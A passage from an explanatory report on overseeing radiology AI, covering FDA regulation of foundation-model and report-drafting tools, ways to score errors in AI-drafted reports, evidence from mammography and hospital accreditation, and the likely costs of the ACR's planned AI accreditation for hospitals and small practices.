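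That would shift some of the burden of finding errors to the hospitals where the tools run. Only months earlier, the FDA had declined to make a similar shift for conventional radiology AI. In a letter dated April 1, 2026, it denied the petition to exempt detection, diagnosis and triage software from part of the 510(k) process. Its reasons included the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring products after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

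### What companies are selling now

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The draft practice parameter that went to the ACR's Council states that the FDA does not currently regulate foundation models that interpret whole images, and that these models are not marketed for patient care in the United States. That description needs two corrections.

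The FDA had begun to clear products built on foundation models before the Council voted. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Aidoc announced clearance of a triage product for abdominal CT with 11 new uses and 3 existing ones, all based on its CARE foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September DeepHealth announced clearance of software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Both products flag suspected findings but do not write a report, so the parameter's sentence is still accurate if "holistic output" means a full interpretation. But a hospital that reads the sentence quickly may conclude that it has no foundation models even if it has already bought a product built on one.

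The parameter's wording also blurs "unregulated" with "unauthorized". Software that drafts a report from an X-ray analyzes a medical image, so it is a device under the January guidance. The FDA has not authorized any such software, so a hospital can't lawfully treat it as an ordinary purchase for patient care. Three developers have so far received only the FDA's breakthrough designation for it: Cognita in March, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. According to Aidoc (2026), its First Read extends the CARE model that underlies its cleared triage product.

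Researchers are already using these tools on patients' X-rays. According to a June news article reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), practices belonging to Radiology Partners, the largest radiology group in the country, and some Aidoc customers were using them in studies approved by ethics boards. Hartford HealthCare planned to start a trial of First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units within a month.

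Reporting software with language models is now an ordinary commercial product. DeepHealth launched a system in June that combines speech recognition with AI-generated findings and summaries, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026). Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026) gives the company's projection that its reporting products will reach 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million exams a year. It also describes plans to show findings and draft text from partner companies' imaging AI directly inside Rad AI's software. A radiologist may then see one block of text that combines output from a regulated device with output from a language model that the FDA has never reviewed.

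Radiology Partners' technology division asked the FDA in August to state when a model that reads both images and text becomes a device, according to the imaging company RT Medical. The January guidance seems to answer this for software sold to interpret scans. It is less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot that can describe an X-ray but whose maker does not offer it for medical use. The division owns Cognita, which is seeking FDA authorization, so it also has a commercial interest in making competitors do the same.

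### Why a drafted report is harder to test

AI-drafted reports are harder to check than the answers of a bleed detector, which are right or wrong, so staff can count the errors. A draft report on one chest X-ray may contain ten statements. It can omit a finding, invent one, put it on the wrong side, get its size wrong or compare the image with an earlier scan that doesn't exist. Staff can't simply check whether the draft matches a correct text, because two good radiologists will describe the same image in different words, and a single word can reverse the meaning, as in "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung."

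Some of these errors barely matter and others could injure someone, so a hospital could score each error by the harm it could cause. It might give 1 point to an error that would not change the patient's care, 4 to one that could delay care or lead to needless tests, and 10 to one that could cause serious harm within hours. Here is an invented draft for a patient in intensive care.

| Correct finding | Draft | Error | Points |
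|---|---|---|---|
| Small collapsed lung on the right | Small collapsed lung on the left | Wrong side | 10 |
| 9 mm nodule in the left lung | Not mentioned | Omission | 4 |
| Moderate fluid around the left lung | Same | None | 0 |
| Breathing tube in the correct position | Same | None | 0 |
| Normal heart size | Same | None | 0 |
| No rib fracture | Old, healed rib fracture | Invented finding | 1 |

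The draft scores 15 points and gets three of the five reportable findings right, or 60%. Another draft could put the collapsed lung on the correct side, miss the nodule and call the fluid "large" instead of "moderate." It would also get three of five right but score 8 points. A hospital that counted only correct findings would rate the two drafts equally, even though a physician who trusted the first might put a chest tube into the wrong side.

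Radiologists will disagree about the weights. Some would give the missed nodule 10 points because it could be an early cancer. The governance group should therefore set the weights before the test and have two radiologists score each draft separately. Counting the words that radiologists change is easier to automate but much less informative, since correcting "left" to "right" changes one word, while rewriting a sentence to suit personal taste may change twenty.

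Serious errors should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. If a hospital scores 200 drafts and finds no 10-point error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (a rough 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of drafts). In a department that reads 40,000 chest X-rays a year, a 1.5% rate would mean 600 dangerous drafts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 drafts with no such error. Few hospitals could score that many by hand, so a shared test makes even more sense for a drafting tool than for a bleed detector.

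Generative models may also give different answers to the same input. Running a sample of X-rays through the model several times would show how often a finding appears in some drafts but not others.

### Studies of AI-drafted reports

One of the larger studies in routine care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system that built its own drafting model. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt et al., 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with the model's drafts and 11,980 that they reported without drafts. The average time fell from 189 seconds to 160 (15.5%) with the drafts, which would save about 49 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in accuracy.

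The researchers also used the model to look for unexpected collapsed lungs in 97,651 X-rays. Its specificity was 99.9%, but its sensitivity was 72.7%, so it missed more than a quarter of the collapsed lungs. The study did not assign X-rays at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the time. A review of 800 reports is also too small to rule out a slight increase in rare, dangerous errors.

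Companies have announced similar and much larger savings. Cognita's preliminary data show an 18% gain in efficiency on chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Harrison.ai reported that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study (95% interval: 43% to 54%). Radiologists in a reader study aren't interrupted by phone calls or trainees' questions, and their mistakes don't affect patients, so hospitals should probably plan on savings closer to Northwestern's.

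Harrison.ai also tested its model on 14 findings that the ACR considers actionable. On average, the draft included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This suggests that the model and the radiologist tend to miss different things, which is promising. But a hospital would also need to know how many abnormalities the radiologist found but the draft left out. It would need to know how many findings the draft invented too, because a model that listed every possible disease in every report would include everything the radiologist missed.

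These time savings don't show how carefully radiologists checked the drafts. Radiologists tend to follow wrong AI suggestions, so some of the time saved may be time they would have spent noticing mistakes. A hospital can test this by putting known errors into practice drafts. If its radiologists name the correct side of the body in 45 of 50 cases when they write quickly from scratch, but in only 35 when they edit a draft that names the wrong side, then using drafts is making their reports less accurate.

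### The Healthcare AI Challenge and the registry

The ACR is a founding member of the Healthcare AI Challenge, a consortium with an online platform where radiologists try out report-drafting models and grade them on common tasks. The platform uses images that the organizers have not released, so developers cannot inflate a model's score by training it on the test images.

A shared platform can collect far more grades than one hospital. It should help hospitals choose between models, particularly before the FDA has reviewed any of them. But it can't show how a model handles images from a hospital's own portable X-ray machine, or whether that hospital's radiologists correct the model's mistakes at the end of a night shift. Graders may also prefer a fluent draft to an accurate one unless they check each statement against the image.

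The ACR also plans to assess report-drafting models in Assess-AI, its registry. In July 2026 it said it was working on an automated way to do this "in the very near future," but it has not published the method. The registry's usual method, which treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer, could miss a drafting model's errors because a report that began as an AI draft may still contain them.

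Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts have a serious error, and radiologists correct 40 of them. A comparison of drafts with final reports would show a 4% error rate. If radiologists grow used to the tool and correct only 20, the measured error rate falls to 2%. The tool appears to have improved, but the number of final reports with a serious error has risen from 10 to 30.

To avoid this, a facility could have a radiologist read a small random sample of exams each month without seeing the drafts. It should also save every original draft with the model's version number. If the reporting software overwrites the draft as the radiologist edits, nobody can later tell whether the model or the radiologist introduced a mistake.

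### The additional oversight

For AI outside FDA regulation, the practice parameter recommends additional oversight and suggests review by the organization's institutional review board (IRB), extra legal and privacy review, and more resources for monitoring. An IRB is a committee that protects people who take part in research, so it is the right body to review a trial of an unauthorized drafting tool. But a hospital using a language model that only shortens dictated findings may not be doing research, and the board may say it has no role. The board decides whether a study's risks are acceptable and whether patients must consent, so its approval doesn't mean that a tool is accurate.

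Legal staff should determine whether the tool is a medical device, because vendors have an incentive to describe their products as text software. They should ask what data the tool receives, because the enforcement policy for text summaries doesn't apply if it receives images as well as dictation. They should also find out who is liable for a wrong draft, which the American College of Radiology lists as an unsettled question about foundation models.

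Monitoring is harder because many of these tools run on another company's model. A vendor of reporting software may build its product on a commercial language model, which the model's developer can update without telling the hospital. The FDA asked for comments on contracts and technical controls that would let device makers detect such updates, and proposed letting model developers voluntarily file information with the agency in confidence. A hospital can require notice of new versions, as it would for any tool, and also run the same 100 test cases through the software every week. A sudden change in the draft reports would indicate that something in the tool has changed.

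A hospital that builds its own model has no vendor to rely on, so it has to write the instructions for use itself and name someone to maintain the model after the data scientist who built it leaves. The developers should not judge the local test of their own model, for the same reason that a vendor should not.

A reviewer could ask for different evidence depending on the tool.

| Tool | FDA status in December 2026 | What a reviewer could ask to see |
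|---|---|---|
| Cleared triage or detection tool built on a foundation model | Regulated and cleared | The same records as for any other cleared tool |
| Language model that summarizes dictated findings | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Legal review of what data the tool receives, scored sample of summaries, log of edits |
| Model that drafts a report from the image | A device that the FDA has not authorized | IRB approval, study protocol, saved drafts, independent readings |
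| Image model built in-house | Disputed | Written legal opinion, local test by people who did not build it, named maintainer |

The reviewer should also ask radiologists to open their reporting software and show which features write text, since the inventory may omit them.

### Whether the same standard should apply

One argument for holding regulated and unregulated tools to the same standard is that an error from either harms the patient just as much. Many referring physicians read only the summary at the end of a report, so if a language model leaves a suspicious mass out of that summary, the result may be the same as if a detection tool had missed the mass on the scan. A tool with no outside review arguably needs more local evidence than a cleared product, which has at least had one. A lower standard would also encourage vendors to avoid FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer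 at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space."

Much of what a manufacturer does to win FDA clearance makes little sense for a hospital. A children's hospital that builds a tool for a rare bone disease may have 40 cases in ten years and no company interested in making a product. If accreditation required evidence on the scale of a 510(k) submission, the hospital would probably abandon the tool, and its patients would get either no AI or an adult product that fits them badly. Text tools are also easier to check than image tools. A radiologist who has just dictated five findings can compare them with a three-line summary in a few seconds, but checking a draft made from an image means reading the image again.

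The ACR told the FDA in February that accreditation could add safeguards beyond the oversight of manufacturers and devices. ACR reviewers could do that best by requiring more proof for tools whose uncaught errors could cause more harm or whose errors are harder for a radiologist to catch. Under that rule, a summarizing tool might need a scored sample of 200 reports and a monthly check. A model that drafts reports from images would need independent readings and a much larger shared test, and would still need both after the FDA cleared it.

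## Whether accreditation improves care and what it costs

No facility has yet earned the ACR's AI accreditation, so there are no results to judge the program by. The closest precedent is the ACR's mammography program, which was voluntary for several years before Congress made accreditation compulsory. Research on whether accredited hospitals have better patient outcomes is less encouraging.

### Mammography before and after the law

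Many facilities did not apply to the ACR's mammography accreditation program while it was voluntary. By 1992, five years after the program began, about 7,200 of an estimated 11,000 facilities had applied and just over 4,600, or 42% of all facilities, had earned accreditation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *MQSA historic success becomes regulatory threat*.

Barnes and Hendrick reported in a 1994 abstract, reposted by radRounds, that 5,856 mammography units (68%) passed at the first attempt and another 18% passed after reapplying. Facilities had applied for 11,162 units, so the percentages evidently leave out unfinished reviews. Poor images of patients caused most failures.

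The first-attempt pass rate rose after the Mammography Quality Standards Act took effect in October 1994, according to ACR's *Passing Results* and the ACR Bulletin.

| Period | Units passing at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Before the Act took effect | About 70% |
| After 1996 | More than 85% |
| 2003 | Nearly 90% |
| 2012 | 93.8% |

The ACR Bulletin credits mandatory accreditation with cutting the failure rate from about 30% to 6%. Federal inspections also suggest that few facilities now have serious problems. The FDA reported that 0.8% of the 8,471 facilities inspected in 2018, or about 68, had a violation in the most serious category.

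Radiation dose did not improve in the same way. Suleiman, Spelic and colleagues (1999) reported in *Mammography in the 1990s* that the average dose was about 1.5 milligrays in 1992 and slightly higher in 1997, well under the limit of 3 milligrays. A small rise doesn't necessarily mean lower quality, because reducing the dose can make the image worse.

### What accreditation cannot take the credit for

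Mammography was already improving before the law. *United States radiological health activities* attributes a substantial improvement between the 1970s and early 1990s to film designed for mammography, better film processing, and grids that block scattered X-rays. By 2012 most facilities had replaced film with digital detectors.

Accreditation was also only one of the Act's requirements. *From Standard Establishment to Precision Intelligence*, a 2026 review, lists others, including standard assessment categories, letters telling patients their results, and annual inspections. Inspectors measured dose and image quality and checked staff qualifications, and facilities that fell short had to correct the problem or face legal action. Every facility got both the ACR's review and inspections, so researchers can't separate their effects.

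Pass rates can also rise without any facility getting better. Suppose 70 of 100 facilities would pass, and half of the other 30 close instead of reapplying. The pass rate among those remaining would be 70 of 85, or 82%. The number of mammography facilities fell from roughly 10,000 when inspections began in 1995 to 8,651 at the start of 2018, although mergers may explain much of that fall. Patients benefit when a bad facility closes if they can reach a better one. Pass rates can also rise because facilities that renew every three years learn which images reviewers like.

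Still, the change was large and quick, and it came when the law forced the most reluctant facilities to apply, which should have lowered the pass rate. Compulsory accreditation probably explains much of the improvement in images. Its effect on patients' health is harder to establish. *Mammogram image quality as a potential contributor to disparities in breast cancer* found that urban breast cancer patients whose mammograms had poorer technologist-related quality tended to have later-stage cancer at diagnosis. Patients with lower incomes were less likely to have had high-quality images. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain some of the link. It also shows that quality still varied between facilities even though all had to be accredited.

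### Hospital accreditation and patient outcomes

American hospitals can qualify for Medicare through a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, or through a state inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups using records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Readmissions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% versus 23.2%). The death rate after six common types of surgery was 2.4% in both groups.

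The comparison group also faced inspections, so the study can't show what would happen without outside review. It does suggest that private accreditation adds little to what state inspection achieves.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a Joint Commission visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Staff don't know which week the surveyors will arrive, so the two groups should be much alike. Of patients admitted during a visit week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 800 admissions. The most likely explanation is that staff are more careful while surveyors are in the building, in which case the benefit mostly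 ends when they leave.

The study with the strongest design is a randomized trial from South Africa, reported in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003). Researchers randomly assigned 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal either to enter an accreditation program or to carry on as before. Over about two years, compliance with the accreditor's standards rose from 38% to 76% in the hospitals that entered the program and from 37% to 38% in the others. But of eight measures of quality, only nurses' opinion of the care clearly improved. The trial was small and short enough that it could have missed a modest benefit, but hospitals can apparently double their scores on an accreditor's standards without much measurable change in care.

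### How far this evidence applies to AI

The hospital studies probably understate the benefit of AI accreditation. Hospital accreditors inspect many things, from fire doors to drug storage, and few of them affect whether a patient with pneumonia survives the month. The ACR's program is much narrower. If an applicant preparing for review discovers that one scanner's head CTs never reach its AI tool for detecting brain bleeds, it can fix the routing rule that afternoon. That improvement would not show up in hospital-wide mortality, so researchers should count the faults found and corrected, or measure the share of bleeds the tool flags.

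The mammography results are probably too optimistic a guide to the effects of AI accreditation. ACR reviewers scored mammograms directly, and a facility with poor images could retrain its technologists or repair its equipment. AI has no equivalent of the test object that every mammography unit has to image. A hospital can change a setting on a vendor's model, restrict the scans it receives, complain or stop using it, but can't repair it. Mammography also improved most sharply with a legal mandate, which AI accreditation doesn't have.

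The program's effect is also hard to measure because participation is voluntary. Hospitals that apply early will tend to have good AI practices already, so if accredited hospitals later have more accurate tools, accreditation may not be the reason.

The ACR could partly solve this by enrolling facilities in random order and comparing the early ones with those still waiting, but it would need far more than 10 facilities. Suppose 10 pilot sites each run 10 tools, and the number of tools with an unnoticed fault falls from 20 before the review to 10 afterwards. That would be an excellent result, but with only 100 tools it would be barely distinguishable from chance. Tools at the same hospital also tend to share faults, which would make the result even less certain.

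### Passing on process and failing on accuracy

Most of the ACR's practice parameter concerns whether a facility has a process, such as a governance group or a local test. A facility can do well on process and still use an inaccurate AI tool, or the reverse.

Imagine a hospital called Lakeside that uses an AI tool to check 400 head CTs a month for bleeding, which 3% of them show. Its governance group keeps complete minutes, a full inventory and a signed training log. Before testing the tool locally, the group set a target of 75% sensitivity. The tool found 9 of the 12 bleeds in the test sample, and the group approved it. Staff have since compared the tool's results with radiologists' reports every month, and the two agree on about 95% of exams, above the hospital's minimum of 91%.

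The tool's true sensitivity at Lakeside is 65%, ten percentage points below the hospital's target, so it misses about 50 of the 144 patients a year who have a bleed. At that sensitivity, it has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least 9 of 12 bleeds. The monthly comparison doesn't reveal the low sensitivity because most exams are normal and the tool is right about nearly all of those.

The parameter sets no minimum sample size, so a strict reviewer who objected to a test with 12 bleeds would have no minimum to cite. Lakeside also chose its own target, as the parameter allows. The American College of Radiology cautions in the preamble that following the parameter will not ensure an accurate diagnosis or a successful outcome.

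Defenders of process checks can reply that Lakeside's problem is easy to discover. Because the hospital keeps every output, a reviewer could count how many of the past year's reports that mention a bleed had no alert. The count, about 50 of 144, would take perhaps an afternoon. At a hospital with no inventory and no saved outputs, the tool could perform just as badly and nobody could find out without running a new study.

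This reply is good but incomplete, because someone still has to do the counting. The South African trial shows what can happen when an accreditor checks mainly for compliance. The ACR could reduce that risk by having reviewers calculate sensitivity from the facility's own records for at least one tool, instead of reading a policy that commits staff to doing so.

If the ACR set a national pass mark for accuracy, such as 85% sensitivity, a trauma hospital with many small bleeds could fail using the same software that passes elsewhere. A rural hospital with 20 bleeds a year could pass or fail by chance. Facilities would also be tempted to build test samples from easy cases. A better rule would require each facility to report its measured sensitivity, the number of positive cases and the range of uncertainty, and to explain any result below its own target. Lakeside would then have to tell its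 governance group about the 50 missed bleeds.

### What it might cost

The ACR's fees for its other programs give a plausible range for the cost of AI accreditation. ACR's *Fees and Payments*, last revised in 2024, lists fees of $3,200 for the first CT or MRI scanner and $2,000 for a basic mammography unit. Radiation oncology accreditation, which requires a site survey, costs $9,500 for the main facility and $3,000 for each additional site. Over a three-year cycle, $3,200 to $9,500 is roughly $1,100 to $3,200 a year.

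Registry participation would cost extra. The ACR previously listed annual fees for Assess-AI from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest. It now charges by the number of exams, plus a one-time implementation fee, according to its *Registration and Participation Fees*. New participants also pay $500 once to open a registry account. The software that connects a facility to the registry is free to install, but the facility has to provide a server or cloud space and someone to set up the connections.

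Staff time is likely to cost much more than any of these fees. The table shows estimates of staff time for two hypothetical organizations, each with one site. The small practice has 5 radiologists and 3 AI tools that each analyze 100 exams a month. The hospital has 34 radiologists and 15 AI tools that each analyze 400 exams a month.

| Work | Small practice, hours a year | Hospital, hours a year |
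|---|---|---|
| Reviewing disagreements (5% of exams, 5 minutes each) | 15 | 300 |
| Two experts reading 400 scans per tool for a local test, once every three years | 27 | 133 |
| Repeating the test after quarterly updates, 2 hours each | 24 | 120 |
| Training every radiologist on each update, 5 minutes each | 5 | 170 |
| Monthly one-hour governance meeting (4 people, or 8 at the hospital) | 48 | 96 |
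| Preparing for review, 60 hours every three years | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 139 | 839 |

At an assumed average of $150 an hour, the time would cost the small practice about $21,000 a year and the hospital about $126,000. At the old Assess-AI prices, fees would add roughly $2,600 to $4,700 for the practice and $3,300 to $5,400 for the hospital. These estimates exclude legal work, servers and the initial connection of each tool, and they depend heavily on how often vendors are assumed to update their products.

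Most of the hours go to testing and monitoring, which the parameter recommends whether or not a facility seeks accreditation. Accreditation adds little more than the fee and the preparation for a facility that already does this work, but nearly all the time and expense is new for one that doesn't. Coombs and colleagues expect the registry's dashboards to reduce the burden of manual audits over time, but they don't estimate by how much.

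*ACR unveils new AI quality assurance program for radiology practices*, by Miliard, quotes Christoph Wald of the ACR calling ARCH-AI "a low-cost, efficient system." That is plausible, since facilities attest to their own compliance. Accreditation will also need trained reviewers to read the evidence, and they will have to be paid or recruited as volunteers.

### Small and rural practices

In the table, the small practice uses about 2.3 minutes of staff time per exam its tools analyze, and the hospital uses 0.7. Testing a tool takes about the same effort whether it will analyze 1,200 scans a year or 4,800. The practice may also be unable to find enough positive cases for the test.

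Small practices would also have paid more per radiologist under the old Assess-AI prices. A practice with 3 radiologists at one site would have paid $1,500, or $500 each, while a group with 60 radiologists at one site would have paid $3,000, or $50 each. Charging by exam volume could be fairer to small practices, depending on the size of the implementation fee. The ACR also discounts its existing accreditation programs for large practices with several sites and scanners.

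The ACR says it designed Assess-AI, its monitoring registry, with small practices in mind. Dana Smetherman, the society's chief executive, told Radiology Business that the ACR had built the registry on the infrastructure of its accreditation programs so that small, large, university and rural practices would "all have the same access." Facilities that already send data to another ACR registry can use the same software for Assess-AI, which should make joining easier.

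Even with equal access to a registry, a rural practice may still lack a data scientist or a spare radiologist. Enrollment so far also leans toward large organizations. The health systems in Assess-AI average about seven facilities each, and those in ARCH-AI average 44.

Exclusion would matter most if insurers began to require accreditation. A rural hospital with no radiologist on site at night may gain more from triage software than a university hospital does, and a requirement it can't afford might lead it to switch the software off. If accreditation stays voluntary, the risk is that well-staffed hospitals will become accredited while others use untested tools on their patients.

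The ACR can reduce both risks. Reviewers could work by video, as they usually do in the Center of Excellence program, where the ACR charges for travel only when a team visits in person. The ACR could also base fees on practice size and accept a local test that several hospitals ran together. The 10 pilot sites could include some small practices, because the ACR would learn little from a pilot of only academic centers about what a practice with five radiologists can manage.

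### The ACR's several roles

Cook said the program gives facilities "an independent way to demonstrate that commitment" to good oversight of AI, Imaging Technology News reported. The ACR is independent of the facilities it will judge and of the companies that make the AI tools, but it wrote the standard with another society and runs a registry that helps facilities meet that standard. Wald presented this range of roles as an advantage in an ACR article about his June 2026 conference talk, saying that the "ACR provides the standards, evaluation programs and performance data" that organizations need.

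Joining one ACR program already gives facilities a reason to join others. The ACR lists participation in its Assess-AI registry as a criterion for ARCH-AI, although *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires only registration. Even a hospital that monitors its tools well with another company's software must still register for Assess-AI. ARCH-AI recognition counts toward the ACR's Center of Excellence award, and facilities with that award pay 15% less to join two of the ACR's other registries.

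The money involved is small so far. If all 26 health systems in Assess-AI had paid the highest of the old fees, the ACR would have received $325,000 a year. If accreditation brought in 1,000 organizations at an average of $3,000, the ACR would receive $3 million. A growing registry would also give the ACR the largest collection of data on how imaging AI performs. The ACR could use that data to improve patient care, and competitors would find the collection hard to match.

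The ACR also represents radiologists, who have a stake in how hospitals use AI. The parameter recommends that only physicians who can judge the output use the technology. This is a sensible precaution with current tools, and studies of automation bias support it, but it also keeps the work with radiologists. If a future tool could safely clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, the ACR would have to decide whether to accredit hospitals that used it that way, and its members would have an interest in the decision.

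An accreditor may also be reluctant to fail facilities run by its own members. Federal oversight limits this risk in mammography, but nobody has comparable power over accreditors of AI. The FDA evaluates mammography accreditors on eight indicators, including how they make decisions, how many facilities they visit and how often they revoke accreditation. Its staff also review files and images from the accreditors. In its report for 2018, the FDA found that one accreditor had made too few site visits and would have to make up the shortfall the next year.

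Coverage in the first days after the announcement consisted mostly of launch notices, and no named critic appears to have directly challenged the ACR's position. The concern about that position follows from how the ACR has arranged its programs and is not evidence that it has treated anyone unfairly. The ACR could address much of the concern by accepting other registries on equal terms, publishing how many applicants fail and why, and including people from outside radiology in decisions and appeals.

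### The case for self-regulation

The best argument for the ACR's role is that its people understand the work. Judging whether a hospital properly tested an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds takes knowledge of CT, brain hemorrhage and how radiologists work when they are tired. Few government inspectors have all of that. A profession can also revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law, which matters when vendors update their products every few months.

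ACR leaders have also made a more political argument. Borgstede and Wilcox, who both worked in the ACR's quality and safety department, wrote in *Quality care and safety know no borders* (2007) that radiologists should "lead rather than follow" in measuring quality, because otherwise insurers and the government would do it in ways that could be worse for patients. They noted that the ACR took on mammography accreditation when the public, insurers and government agencies were already questioning the quality of mammograms.

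The history of mammography supports only part of this argument. The ACR identified the problem, wrote workable standards and recruited reviewers years before Congress acted, and Diagnostic Imaging says today's federal rules are based largely on the ACR's program. But while accreditation was purely voluntary, more than half of facilities went without it, presumably including many of the worst.

### Government rules, vendor duties and independent laboratories

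Congress could make AI accreditation compulsory, as it did for mammography, and have the FDA supervise the accreditors. That would reach facilities that never volunteer, but the law would be slow to adapt. The mammography law remained largely unchanged through two reauthorizations, which did little harm while the job was taking a clear X-ray of a breast. A law on AI written in 2024 might have barely covered software that drafts radiology reports. Lawmakers could partly avoid this problem by requiring accreditation and leaving the technical details to the accreditors. They would still want evidence that accreditation works before imposing its cost on every practice.

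Regulators could instead make vendors do more of the monitoring. A vendor can see results from hundreds of hospitals, so it could notice a fault that appears in one case in 5,000, which no single hospital would detect. According to the ACR, the petition that the FDA denied in April 2026 would have paired new monitoring duties with an exemption from premarket review. The FDA could require such monitoring without granting the exemption.

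Vendors would still have a commercial reason to interpret the results generously, and they usually can't see the radiologist's final report. They also can't make sure that a hospital sends the right scans or trains its night staff. Vendor monitoring would therefore take over only some of the work in the table above.

Laboratories with no stake in sales could test the products. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a network of public and private labs for evaluating medical AI. A lab that had scans from 2,000 patients with a bleed could measure a tool's sensitivity to within about 1.5 percentage points, far more precisely than a hospital with 50 such patients could. The lab would need scans that developers had never seen, and would have to repeat the test for each new version. It would also need income that didn't come from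 the companies whose products it grades.

A lab can't detect a problem at a particular hospital, such as a scanner that has stopped sending its images, so each hospital would still need a short local test. Small practices would gain the most from a lab's results, but only if the ACR accepted those results as evidence for accreditation, including results from labs it doesn't run.
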